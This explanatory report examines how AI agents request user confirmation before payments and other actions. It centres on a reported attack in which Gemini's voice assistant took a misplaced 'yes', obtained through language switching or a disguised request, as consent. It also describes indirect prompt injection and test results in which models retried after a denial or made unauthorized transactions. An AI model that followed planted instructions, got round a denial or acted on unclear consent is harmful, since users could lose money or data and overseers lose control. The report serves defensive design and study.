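# Language switching, disguised confirmations and the authorization checks of AI agents

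## What a confirmation step protects, and the failure reported in 2026

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that can also act through other software. It can send an email, delete a file or make a payment. Many agents stop before such an action and ask a person to approve it. The confirmation step includes the pause, the request, the person's reply and the decision whether to go ahead.

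Ordinary products already include this step. Google designed Gemini, its AI assistant, to require the user's confirmation before it makes a purchase in a phone app, according to Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* is less definite. It says Gemini "aims to ask" before it sends a message or changes a delivery address, and it lists an order placed without the user's confirmation among the risks. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that Google enforces confirmation when an agent connected to Workspace, its office software, sends email, changes who can open a file or makes bulk edits.

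### Agents and tool calls

Suppose an English speaker asks her assistant every morning to summarise her new messages. The assistant can also pay bills from her bank account, and she owes 40 euros to the plumber who repaired her sink.

To pay the plumber, the language model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its parameters. Here the tool is a payment function, and the parameters are the plumber's account, the amount and the currency. Ordinary software receives the call and carries it out. If the model had written 4,000 instead of 40, the software would have paid that amount too, unless a separate limit stopped it.

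A tool call need not record why the model made it. The same request for 40 euros could follow from the user's instruction to pay, from the model's misreading of a message that said "40 euros, no hurry", or from a message that somebody wrote to trigger a payment. The payment software cannot tell these cases apart from the amount and the account number. Asking the user is the most direct way to find out whether she wants the payment.

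### Instructions in outside text

The danger in the last of those cases is called indirect prompt injection. A prompt is the text that a language model receives as input. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious instruction. In an indirect one, the attacker puts it into something the agent will read later while working for an innocent user, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), which credits Greshake and colleagues with showing the threat in 2023, defines the problem as outside content influencing the agent although its source has no legitimate right to direct it. The plumber, for example, may ask for his money, but he has no right to order the assistant to send it.

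*PlanGuard* (2026), a proposal for defending agents, puts the intended arrangement into a formula:

*a* = *A*(*I*, *T*)

Here *a* is the sequence of actions, *A* is the agent, *I* is the user's instruction and *T* is the set of tools the agent can call. Outside text, which the paper labels *C*, does not appear on the right-hand side. The agent may read it, but it should not affect how the agent decides what to do.

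That works well for the morning summary. The instruction is to summarise, so no message should lead to a payment. It is harder to apply when she says "pay the plumber what he asked for". She has decided to pay, but the amount, 40, has to come from the plumber's message. Many useful errands depend on outside text in this way, so an agent that took nothing from it could not run them.

A language model also cannot reliably separate instructions from data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes the usual remedies, such as marking some text as data or training a model to prioritize real instructions, as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them on their behalf.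 If an assistant has access to a bank account and the sender of a message does not, a message that can steer the assistant in effect gives the sender that access.

Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the NCSC's warning that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that an older class of database attacks can be.

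The harm an injection can cause depends on what the agent can do. *PlanGuard* separates attacks that produce bad text from attacks that trigger unauthorized tool calls, and argues that the second kind carries a much higher risk of irreversible damage, such as deleted files or transferred funds. *AgentSys* (2026), another defence proposal, adds that a user can be exposed by a harmless request to fetch a page or message that contains an injection. An attacker can also plant the same instruction in many places and wait for agents to find it.

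An agent can usually read and summarise without interruption, because the user can ignore a poor summary or ask for another. It should ask before making a payment, because the money may be impossible to recover. This confirmation step is a second line of defence when planted text has led the agent to propose an action, and it is equally useful when there is no attacker and the model has made a mistake.

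### Who is speaking, and what they have agreed to

Authentication establishes who somebody is, and authorization establishes what that person has agreed to or has the right to do. An assistant needs both before it pays a plumber, and passing one check is not evidence of passing the other. For example, a phone may correctly identify its owner's voice and recognise that she said "yes", but if she thought she was answering a different question, she has not consented to the payment.

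According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, Gemini hands the browser to the user when it reaches a sign-in page, and she proves her identity to the website herself. Before taking an action with real-world impact, Gemini pauses and asks her for explicit confirmation.

Help Net Security reports that Google's cloud customers can require either multi-factor authentication or human approval before an agent changes access rights or modifies live systems. Multi-factor authentication requires further proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. This is good evidence that the right employee is present, but it does not by itself show that the employee knows which access right the agent is about to change.

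A user who allows her assistant to use a payment tool in general hasn't thereby decided whether it should pay a particular person a particular amount today. In Google's description, a separate safeguard is meant to catch high-impact actions before they run, even where the user has chosen "Always allow" for a tool or a site. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the related point that an action can be acceptable on its own and still complete a series of steps that the user had forbidden. Its stated aim is to make consent "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

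Her "yes" protects her only if she notices the request, understands it and means her answer as a reply to it, and if the payment that then runs is the one the request described. Any of these conditions can fail on its own, and the recorded reply will still be "yes", because the word has no content apart from the question it answers.

A confirmation step that meets all these conditions still does not address one kind of deception. If a false message persuades her that the plumber has changed banks, she may read the new account number, understand the request and approve it. The agent will have done what she agreed to, but she agreed because of a false belief that an accurate description of the action will not necessarily correct.

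### The failure in Gemini's voice assistant

*Gemini’s Secret Affair*, published by the security company SafeBreach on 3 June 2026, reported that Google's Gemini voice assistant could count a user's "yes" as consent to an action the user had not understood or heard described.

The evidence is a set of demonstrations by one researcher, Or Yair. In them the assistant opened connected windows, saved a false fact to its long-term memory and set up a recurring task, each after a reply that was not meant as approval. There is little reason to doubt that the failure occurred. According to SafeBreach, Google acknowledged the vulnerabilities and gave the work high priority. Google's security team had also thanked Yair by name a year earlier for his work on its defences.

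SafeBreach gives no success counts for the confirmation failure, so a reader cannot tell whether the assistant accepted the misplaced "yes" nearly every time or only occasionally. The only rate it reports is for an older attack, which Gemini refused in all of Yair's attempts, but he does not say how many he made. SafeBreach also reports no trial with people who did not know what was being tested. The researcher expects that an ordinary user would answer "yes", which is plausible but was not measured.

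The reported failure also concerns only one product. Another company's assistant might handle replies differently, and so might a version of Gemini that asks the user to tap a button. The Hacker News (2026) reports that there is no evidence of anyone using the technique against real victims, and that SafeBreach lists no entry for it in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The reason the step failed is less certain. Yair could not see Google's code, so he varied what he tried and watched what the assistant refused. From this he inferred that the authorization check, the automated part of a confirmation step that decides whether an action counts as approved, "probably" looked at the user's last message and the assistant's last output to judge whether a bare "yes" made sense as approval. The Hacker News describes this as his reading "from black-box testing", which means testing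 a system without being able to inspect its inner workings.

His reading fits what he saw, but other designs would fit too. For instance, a check might compare the proposed action with the question the assistant had just asked, find that both concerned the same thing, and let the action through. That check would have examined the action correctly but still failed, because it had no information about whether the user had understood the question. There may also have been no separate check, and the refusals may have come from the model's own training. The demonstrations are therefore stronger evidence that the system failed to account for the user's understanding than of what it did examine.

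### Google's response

SafeBreach reported its findings to Google on 17 August 2025. SafeBreach says Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to Google's content classifier had mitigated the attacks. The Hacker News notes that the fix runs on Google's servers, so users had no update to install.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes content classifiers as machine-learning models that detect malicious instructions in material such as emails and files, so that the assistant can disregard them. The post lists the user confirmation framework as a separate layer, with deleting calendar events as its example. Gavish also separates the two. He places user confirmation among the deterministic defences, which engineers can adjust by changing a configuration, while machine-learning defences need retraining on new attacks.

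A better filter helps the woman with the plumber's bill. If it removes the planted instruction, the assistant never shows her the misleading request and the money stays where it is. But the fix as described acts before the confirmation step. Google may also have changed the consent check without saying so. If it did not, a planted instruction that got past the filter could succeed through the same weakness as before, and Google writes that no detector catches every injection attempt.

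Google's newer, undated description of Gemini's defences does include a check that uses more than the conversation. Before an action changes something on a website or in a connected tool, the check compares the user's original request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the action. The description does not mention the voice assistant, though, or explain how the system interprets a spoken "yes". Google is also offering businesses a similar check. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a preview feature in which a second model can block a tool call before it runs if the call breaks the business's rules.

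One demonstrated failure in one assistant leaves two questions open about confirmation steps in general. The first is whether they can be defeated this way, either by language switching, which puts part of a conversation into a language the person does not read, or by a disguised confirmation, a request for consent that the person does not recognise as one. The second is whether the authorization check examines the action content (the tool, target, parameters and effects of what would run) or only the surface context (recent conversation that looks like approval, whatever the action does).

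## How an action is stopped for approval

A confirmation step for the plumber's 40 euros has five stages: the system decides that the payment needs approval, writes the request, delivers it to the user, interprets her reply, and then makes or drops the payment. A language model, fixed code (software that follows rules written in advance) or the user interface may handle each stage, and these three work from different information.

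### From the tool call to the payment

If the model decides whether to request approval, it can use the whole conversation, including the user's instruction, the plumber's message and anything else the agent has read. Fixed code may receive only the tool call. It can compare the amount with a limit, but it can't use the user's instruction unless a developer passes that in too.

Either the model or code can also write the approval request. A model can write "Shall I pay the plumber for the sink?", which is easy to understand but may be wrong, because the model writes the sentence separately from the tool call. Code can copy the account number and amount directly from the call, so these details will match what runs, though a long account number may mean little to the person reading it.

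The interface then shows the request on a screen or reads it aloud. It can detect a tap or an open window, but not whether the user has understood the text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a partial remedy called Watch Mode. When the agent uses its visual browser somewhere sensitive, such as in a bank account, the software pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This makes it more likely that someone is there to notice a mistake, though they may still misread the page.

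If the user taps a button, code handles her reply. If she types or speaks, a model may have to work out whether "yes, fine, and what's the weather tomorrow?" answers the approval request. The model must infer what she meant from the surrounding words and perhaps the pending tool call.

Finally, code runs the payment or returns a refusal to the agent. The model receives a refusal as more text and can try again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this using Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex in which a second model can block a command. Each trial began just after a denial. At the highest reasoning setting, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of trials, mostly by retrying something similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The denial message told the agent to avoid similar actions, so the result may not hold when a user simply says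 "no".

### When the model decides to ask

OpenAI trains its models to ask for confirmation according to a written policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company puts this policy in the system message, instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. OpenAI can therefore change the policy quickly when it finds a problem, and developers who build on the model can adapt it to their own products.

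This arrangement suits an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Its tool call may contain only the coordinates of a click. The code that performs the click cannot determine from these whether the button there is "Next" or "Buy now", but a model with a picture of the page usually can. The model may also recognise that a form is about to send somebody's medical details to a stranger, even if no developer anticipated that form.

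The disadvantage is that the same model reads the outside text and decides whether to ask for approval. If a planted instruction misleads it about the payment, it may also misjudge whether the payment needs approval. Training reduces this risk but has not removed it. The Astra card reports results on a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, covering coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover several kinds of harm, including data theft and unauthorized transactions, so they don't show how often an attack suppressed a confirmation request.

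OpenAI obtained a better result with dots, its always-on agents powered by Astra. Over 100 runs, it sent them 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks, and recorded no successful attack, although the attacking system had a copy of the confirmation policy. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, the agents commonly withheld risky actions and notified or asked the user. However, the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training Astra, so the agents may have been better prepared for them than for attacks from an unfamiliar system. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots sought confirmation. OpenAI changed the policy and reports that this mitigated the problems in the scenarios it tested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

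A pause can also come from outside the agent's own model. OpenAI lists a separate monitor for the o3 version of its browsing agent, Operator. The monitor examines the current screenshot and pauses execution if it detects suspicious activity, so the system has another chance to stop when the agent has missed a problem. The agent still asks for confirmation before it finalizes a transaction.

### When code intercepts the call

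Symfony's *Human in the Loop*, a guide for developers who use the Symfony web framework, shows the other approach on a small scale. Before any tool runs, the software sends out an event containing the tool call. A listener, which is a short function written by the developer, receives the event and can do one of the following:

- let the call run
- deny it and return a reason to the model
- skip the tool and return a substitute result.

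In the simplest version, the listener prints the tool's name and arguments and waits for the user to type a reply. The tool runs only if she types "y" or "Y"; any other reply, even "yes", counts as a refusal. The code doesn't try to work out what she meant, so friendly conversation beforehand can't change how it treats her reply.

Planted text may still influence which tool call the model produces, but the call cannot run until it has passed through the listener. This guarantee covers only actions that go through the listener, so it does not cover a payment that the same agent makes through another connection.

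Confirming every call would soon become tiresome, so the guide adds a policy that can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. Its example automatically allows any tool whose name contains "read", "get", "list", "search", "find" or "show". This rule is consistent but can be wrong. A tool named "delete_thread" would run without confirmation, because "thread" contains "read". The guide presents the policy as a simple example, and a developer could avoid this mistake by listing the permitted tools individually. A list would help less with a tool that can run any command on a computer, because the same tool name would cover both harmless and destructive actions.

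Symfony's guide also shows how to remember decisions. If the user answers "always", the code stores her answer under the tool's name and doesn't ask about that tool again. The prompt in this version shows the tool's name but not the arguments. Suppose the woman with the plumber's bill chooses "always" for her payment tool. A later call to pay a stranger 4,000 euros would still trigger the event, but the listener would find her earlier answer and allow the payment.

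A developer can combine the two approaches. Interception by code is safer for a payment function, because the developer knows in advance that every use of it moves money. It is much less useful for mouse clicks, because asking for approval before each one would make the agent almost unusable. For clicks, the developer needs the model's judgement, but can still set a fixed limit on what the browser may reach.

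### Google's layers and the Policy Engine

Google's published design puts several defences before and after the confirmation request. If a user asks Gemini to summarise her email, content classifiers first look for malicious instructions in the messages. The system may then block the response completely, remove the unsafe material or let everything through. Google also surrounds the content with reminders to the model to carry out the user's task and ignore instructions from elsewhere. Other software removes suspicious links from the answer and blocks external images, which attackers can use to send private data out. If one of these defences stops an attack, the user may receive a notification explaining what happened.

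The user confirmation framework covers actions that could do damage even after this filtering. In Google's calendar example, a user asks Gemini to delete all her events on a Saturday. Gemini finds three events, displays their details and asks her to confirm. An important strength of this request is that she can check the actual events before Gemini deletes them.

Gavish classes user confirmation as a deterministic defence, along with link sanitization and tool-chaining policies. Tool chaining means using one tool after another, such as reading an email and then opening a website. A policy can restrict which combinations the agent may use. A central Policy Engine holds the settings for tool chaining, links and baseline tool calls. Changing these settings is quicker than updating a classifier. To update a classifier, Google generates variations of a new attack, retrains the classifier on some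 of them and tests it on others.

Gavish doesn't define "deterministic", but in computing the word normally means that the same input always produces the same output. For example, a rule that deleting a calendar event requires confirmation applies whenever the system identifies an action as a deletion, regardless of how the model interprets the conversation. This is an advantage over relying on the model to follow the rule.

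A fixed rule doesn't settle every part of a confirmation in conversation. In the calendar example, a model has to understand which Saturday the user meant. It may also write the question and decide whether her typed or spoken answer means "yes". Google describes the framework as "contextual" but doesn't explain what interprets the reply. If a model does, it could mistake an unrelated remark for the approval that the rule requires. The events would then be deleted without her approval, even though the rule and the code worked as intended.

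For this reason, the label "deterministic" describes the trigger better than it describes the whole confirmation step. A button with fixed text and a fixed effect could make the reply deterministic too. Even then, the user would need to check that the model had selected the right events to delete.

### How often OpenAI's agents ask

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card from July 2025 reports the agent's "confirmation recall", the percentage of the time that it correctly confirms with the user before a relevant action. Overall recall was 91.0%, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of limitations in the test. For critical actions, recall was 100.0% for financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9% for high-stakes communications.

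The GPT-5.6 card, published a year later, reports scores for confirmations during computer use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for general confirmation. OpenAI gives no definition next to these scores, but the categories closely resemble those of 2025, so they probably measure recall too. If so, Sol failed to ask before about 2 in 100 of the financial transactions tested and about 7 in 100 of the general actions. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for financial transactions, but the table has no sample sizes or margins of error, so Sol's lower score is weak evidence of a decline. The general score has barely changed, ranging from 0.91 to 0.94 across the seven models in the table.

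Recall measures only how often an agent asks for approval when it should. An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall but be very annoying to use. A full assessment would also count unnecessary requests, since people have to read those too.

An agent can ask for approval every time without obtaining valid consent. Suppose the assistant asks the English speaker in Finnish, which she cannot read, to approve the plumber's payment, and she answers "yes" because she assumes it has offered to read her the next message. A test that checks only whether the agent asked before acting would record a success. SafeBreach demonstrated failures of this kind with Gemini.

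One test in the Astra card comes closer to measuring the consequences. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging and sales software, and gave them deliberately difficult tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI counted the harmful outcomes, first without the confirmation policy and then with it.

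| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Some rates for individual outcomes are higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated them only over tasks where that outcome could occur. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. Astra made fewer mistakes without the policy and improved less with it. Its rate of data exfiltration, the release of data to someone who should not have it, did not improve. One possible reason is that a model can follow a policy about sharing private data only if it detects that it is about to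 share some.

These results are good evidence that telling a model when to ask can prevent harm. They don't show how often the model asked, or whether the remaining failures happened because it didn't ask or because it misunderstood the answer. They also can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose.

### What remains after the turn ends

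Tool-chaining policies can reduce how often the system has to rely on a person's consent. How much they help depends partly on how long they apply, which Gavish doesn't specify. A narrow rule, for example, might block the payment tool during any turn in which the agent reads outside text, where a turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response.

During the morning summary, this rule blocks payments once the agent reads the messages, so a planted instruction cannot move any money. The user's next message starts a new turn, and if the agent reads nothing new from outside, the rule no longer blocks the payment tool. But the morning's messages may still be in the conversation, and the model can still act on them. If it then proposes a payment, the protection depends on whether the system asks the user for consent and correctly interprets her reply.

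The developer could keep the block in place for as long as outside text remains in the conversation. That would close the gap between turns, but the assistant could no longer pay the plumber when the user reads his message and asks it to. She would have to start a new conversation and enter the amount herself. A looser rule would allow the payment with confirmation, but the outcome would then depend on the consent check again.

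A test of dots suggests that earlier work can affect later actions. OpenAI gave the agents a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without explicit notice. Moderate violations of those limits, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, appeared in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations. In a separate test, the agents responded correctly in all 17 cases where somebody explicitly changed their permissions. Neither test examined planted instructions, but the results suggest that agents handle explicit changes in their authority better than changes they have to infer.

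The agent may have to make that kind of inference when the user replies only "yes" in a later turn. Several requests may have accumulated since the agent read the messages, and the user may be answering any of them, or simply agreeing with the last thing the assistant said.

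## How a reply is matched to an action

Before the assistant can treat a "yes" as approval of the plumber's payment, the software has to work out which question the user was answering.

### Where "yes" gets its meaning

Many linguists treat "yes" as a word that refers back to an earlier part of the conversation. Krifka, in *Propositional discourse referents and anaphora in dialogue* (2025), argues that a yes/no question introduces a proposition, a statement that can be true or false. Someone who answers "yes" refers back to that proposition and asserts it. "Yes" is therefore like the pronoun in "It is black", which a listener cannot interpret without knowing that the topic is Bill's car. *Propositional anaphors*, a philosophy paper, also argues that "yes" and "no" refer to propositions.

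*Response particles beyond answering* describes a different explanation, from the linguist Anders Holmberg. He thinks "yes" comes with a whole sentence that the speaker leaves unpronounced. If the question is "Did you feed the dog?", the full answer is "Yes, I fed the dog". The two theories differ on grammar, but in both the content of the answer comes from the question, so the same "yes" means something else if the question changes.

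A "yes" can also be ambiguous when there is only one question. Krifka argues that a negated sentence introduces two propositions, the negative one and the positive one inside it. If the assistant asks "You don't want to pay the plumber today?" and the user says "yes", she may mean that she doesn't want to pay him or that she does. Whichever she meant, software that searched the conversation for a question about paying the plumber and a "yes" would find both.

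Krifka also separates committing to a statement from going along with it. A listener who says "okay", or says nothing, lets the statement become part of what both speakers take for granted, but doesn't become responsible for it. To make a payment, the agent needs the user's decision to pay, and her failure to object is much weaker evidence of one.

### When a question has been asked

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) argues that a speaker who utters a question has not succeeded in asking it until the listener understands it. In a recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers "no" only after he says "yeah".

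In what Clark and Brennan call grounding, speakers try to establish that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. How much evidence they need depends on what is at stake. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of Don, who is arranging to meet Michael at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it doesn't matter much whether Michael is on time, Don needs less evidence that Michael got the message. Likewise, an assistant can start a song after a vague reply, but it needs better evidence before it sends money.

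After someone speaks, the listener can be in one of four states:

- she didn't notice that anyone spoke
- she noticed, but didn't hear the words correctly
- she heard the words correctly, but didn't understand what the speaker meant
- she understood.

The user could say "yes" in any of these states. In the first, she might be talking to her son. In the third, she might be guessing that the assistant has offered to continue.

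People also say "yeah" or "uh huh" to keep a conversation moving. Clark and Brennan treat these words as signs that the listener thinks she has understood so far and isn't going to interrupt. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Conversation and its Structure*, show how easily such a word could pass for agreement. In their example, a customer tells a travel agent "OK I'll take the 5ish flight", the agent reads back the date, times and flight number, and the customer says "OK" again. They suggest labelling the first "OK" as part of an acceptance and the second as only an acknowledgment. A system that looked only at the second would reach the right result here only because the customer had already chosen the flight.

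A longer answer gives the other speaker a chance to discover a misunderstanding. Clark and Brennan quote an exchange in which a woman asks Chico Marx where she can get hold of him, and he replies that he is very ticklish. His answer shows her that he has misunderstood. If she had asked whether she could get hold of him tomorrow, he could have said "yes", and she would have learned nothing about what he thought she meant.

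When exact details matter, people often repeat them. In a study of British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, callers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. Clark and Brennan also list bank accounts and dollar amounts among the things people try to get word for word. "Yes, forty euros" is therefore much better evidence than "yes" that the user heard the amount, but it doesn't show that she knows who will receive the money.

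### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for booking flights, faced a version of this problem long before language models. The textbook chapter *Dialogue and Conversational Agents* describes two ways these systems confirmed what a caller had said. In explicit confirmation, the system asks directly, with a question such as "Do you want to leave from Baltimore?" In implicit confirmation, it includes what it heard in its next question, such as "When do you want to travel to Berlin?" If the caller actually said Bergen, they have to notice the mistake and object. Explicit confirmation makes errors easier to correct, but it is awkward and lengthens the call.

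The simplest of these systems asked a fixed series of questions, one at a time. At the end, the system repeated the cities and dates in a single question and made the booking if the caller said "yes". According to the chapter, one advantage of this design is that it is always clear which question the caller is answering. But callers have to answer exactly that question and can't explain what they want in their own words. An assistant that allows free conversation loses this certainty, so it has to track open questions in some other way or infer which one the user meant.

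Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (1999), in *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, measured how people reply to both kinds of confirmation. Twenty people made 120 calls to two Dutch train timetable systems, and the researchers analysed 443 exchanges. Callers said "yes" or something similar to 92.8% of explicit questions with the right details and 6.1% of those with wrong details. When callers answered "yes" to an explicit question, the details were right 97% of the time.

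That figure is encouraging for relying on ordinary replies, but it is probably too high. The researchers left out 44 exchanges, including those in which a caller accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. They don't report how many of the 44 were wrong acceptances. If all of them were, and all followed explicit questions, the figure would fall to about 79%. The callers also knew the right details because they had been given journeys to ask about. A user who never asked for a payment has no such details to check the question against.

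The study also suggests how to treat unclear replies. When an explicit question contained an error, only 56.6% of callers said "no", and 37.1% said neither "yes" nor "no". A system that stopped only at "no" would have missed about 43% of the errors. One that stopped at anything other than "yes" would have caught 94% of them, but it would also have stopped about 7% of the time when the details were right.

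Implicit confirmation is riskier for payments than for timetable enquiries. If a caller to a timetable line answers the next question without correcting the system, that is reasonable evidence that it understood her. In Krahmer and colleagues' study, callers corrected the mistake in 92.3% of their replies to a wrong implicit confirmation, although there were only 29 such exchanges. But suppose an assistant says "I'll pay the plumber 40 euros. Which message should I read next?" and the user answers "the one from my sister". On Krifka's account, she has at most gone along with the statement about the plumber. She may not have noticed it, because the question she had to answer was about something else. An implicit confirmation can therefore become a disguised one even when nobody intends to deceive her.

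The confirmation also has a different purpose. The telephone systems asked for it mainly because they might have misheard the caller. An agent about to pay a bill also has to find out whether the user has understood the agent.

### Two checks on one payment

An authorization check can use the conversation in a weak way or a strict way. A **surface check** passes if the recent conversation contains a question compatible with the action and an affirmative reply. A **content check** requires both of these and four further conditions:

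- the request for this action is the only question waiting for an answer
- the user received the request and understood it
- the details in the request match the tool call's parameters
- the reply came after the request.

The researcher who tested Gemini thought its check probably worked like the surface check. The content check describes what valid consent would require, though software may not be able to test all of it.

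Suppose the assistant asks "Shall I pay the plumber 40 euros, and is that all for today?" and the user says "yes". The table shows the result of each check for this exchange and for versions with a different question or payment. The user replies "yes" in every row. Unless otherwise noted in the row, she has heard and understood everything and replies after the assistant has finished. A question counts as compatible if it asks about making a payment.

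| What the assistant asks | Payment that would run | Surface check | Content check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall I pay the plumber 40 euros, and is that all for today?" | 40 euros to the plumber | Passes | Fails: two questions are waiting |
| "Shall I pay the plumber 40 euros?" | 40 euros to the plumber | Passes | Passes |
| "Shall I pay the plumber 40 euros?" | 4,000 euros to the plumber | Passes | Fails: the amount is different |
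| "Shall I pay the plumber 40 euros?" | 40 euros to the electrician | Passes | Fails: the payee is different |
| "Shall I pay the plumber?" | 40 euros to the plumber | Passes | Fails: the request gives no amount |
| "Shall I pay the plumber 40 euros, shall I move your dentist's appointment, and is that all for today?" | 40 euros to the plumber | Passes | Fails: three questions are waiting |
| "Shall I pay the plumber 40 euros?", while she is talking to her son | 40 euros to the plumber | Passes | Fails: she didn't hear the request |
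| "Is that all for today?" | 40 euros to the plumber | Fails: no question about a payment | Fails: no question about a payment |

In the original example, the user probably means "yes" to both questions. But she may be answering only the last one, because she wants to finish and has stopped thinking about the plumber. If a "yes" can answer any one or more of *n* waiting questions, it has 2ⁿ − 1 possible readings. That gives one reading for a single question, three for two questions and seven for three. Some readings are more likely than others, but the word alone doesn't rule any of them out. When the content check refuses, it may delay a payment she wanted, and she has to answer one more question.

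The errors in the rows with the wrong amount and the wrong payee are more serious. The surface check passes both because it compares only the kind of action. A developer could also have it compare the payee's name, which would stop the payment to the electrician. Each added comparison does part of what the content check does, so a real product may fall somewhere between the two checks.

The content check can also be too strict. When the assistant asks "Shall I pay the plumber?", the user may already know that the bill is 40 euros. If she gave the amount herself a moment earlier, a developer could reasonably let the check take the missing amount from her instruction. Taking it from the plumber's message would be less safe, because she may not have read that message.

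As the last row shows, the surface check is right to stop a payment when the user says only "yes" and nobody has asked her about one, because a bare "yes" can't approve a payment without such a question. If someone has asked, the check establishes only that she could have meant to approve the payment. An agent that makes the payment on this basis is assuming that she did. None of this applies if she says "pay the plumber 40 euros" without being asked, because that sentence specifies the payment itself.

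### What a transcript can prove

Software can test some of the content check's conditions using the conversation transcript and the tool call. The easiest to test is whether the details match. If the request contains "40 euros" and the call contains 4,000, a simple comparison finds the difference. The payee is harder to check, because the request may contain "the plumber" while the call contains an account number, so the software needs a reliable record of which account is the plumber's.

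A transcript also contains every question the assistant asked, but it can be hard to tell which ones are still open. Jurafsky and Martin point out that another exchange can come between a question and its answer. In their example, a travel agent is looking for a return flight on the 15th when the customer interrupts to ask what day of the week that is. They settle this, then return to the flight. An assistant that matched each reply to the nearest question would sometimes choose the wrong one. A safer design would keep a list of open requests and close each one when the user answers it or changes the subject.

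A transcript of speech can be misleading about the order of request and reply. An assistant may record a whole sentence as soon as the model writes it, several seconds before the user hears the end. If the user says "yes" after the first few words, the transcript may place her reply after a complete question that she only partly heard. A record of when the audio played would solve this.

The transcript doesn't show whether she heard and understood the request. In the table, the second row and the row in which she is talking to her son can produce the same transcript and the same tool call. A check that receives only these has no basis for passing one and stopping the other, even with a more capable model. The same problem arises if the request is in Finnish. The transcript shows the language, which is a good reason to doubt that an English speaker understood, but it doesn't show whether she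 reads Finnish.

Putting a request in writing can make the user more likely to understand it. Clark and Brennan observe that speech fades quickly, while a written message can be reviewed. A user who misses the amount in a spoken request has to ask for it again. If the request is on a screen, she can look back before she answers, though the software can't tell whether she did.

A developer therefore has to use something the software can observe as a substitute for the user's understanding. The assistant might ask the user to say the amount, or show it next to the approval button. Software can also tie her approval to one exact tool call, so that it doesn't authorize a payment of a different amount. These measures prevent many mistakes, but she could still repeat "forty euros" without knowing that she is approving a payment.

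### The case for reading the conversation

People often consent in ordinary speech, so an agent should not accept only formal approvals. A user who says "yes, go on, pay him" has clearly approved the payment, but the simplest Symfony example, which accepts only the letter "y", would treat her answer as a refusal.

Formal questions also have drawbacks. The speech software company Nuance warns developers in *Requesting confirmation* that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of an interaction and frustrate users. This is a vendor's advice rather than a measured result, but Krahmer and colleagues also note that users may find the extra turns annoying. Frequent prompts could lead to approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, and a tap on a formal button may then be no better evidence than a casual "yes".

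In several rows of the table, reading the conversation does help. A model can infer that the user probably meant to answer both questions in the original example, find the amount in her earlier instruction when the request leaves it out, or detect that she sounded unsure. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, offer a sensible way to use this kind of evidence. Their system uses a reply to a confirmation to raise or lower its confidence in its interpretation of what the user said, rather than treating the reply as final. They report that this worked significantly better than the fixed rules most systems used at the time. An agent could apply the same idea to consent and require more confidence for a payment than for a song.

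But even a careful reading of the conversation won't reveal a wrong amount or payee in the tool call unless the software also checks the call. Nor will it reveal that the user was talking to her son. The argument for ordinary speech is a good reason to let a model interpret her reply, but it isn't a reason to skip comparing what the assistant asked with what would run.

The travel agent's call shows that consent can be informal even when the details are exact. The customer asks for "the 5ish flight" on the 11th, and the agent replies with the departure and arrival times and the flight number, so she can correct any mistake. She never answers a formal yes/no prompt. An assistant could accept an equally casual instruction about the plumber and then state the exact payment before making it.

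Nuance's advice to confirm related items as a group is also compatible with the content check. The payee, the amount and the date belong to one payment, so the assistant can put them in one question. Whether the user has anything else to do today is a separate question, which the assistant can ask after she has answered the one about the 40 euros.

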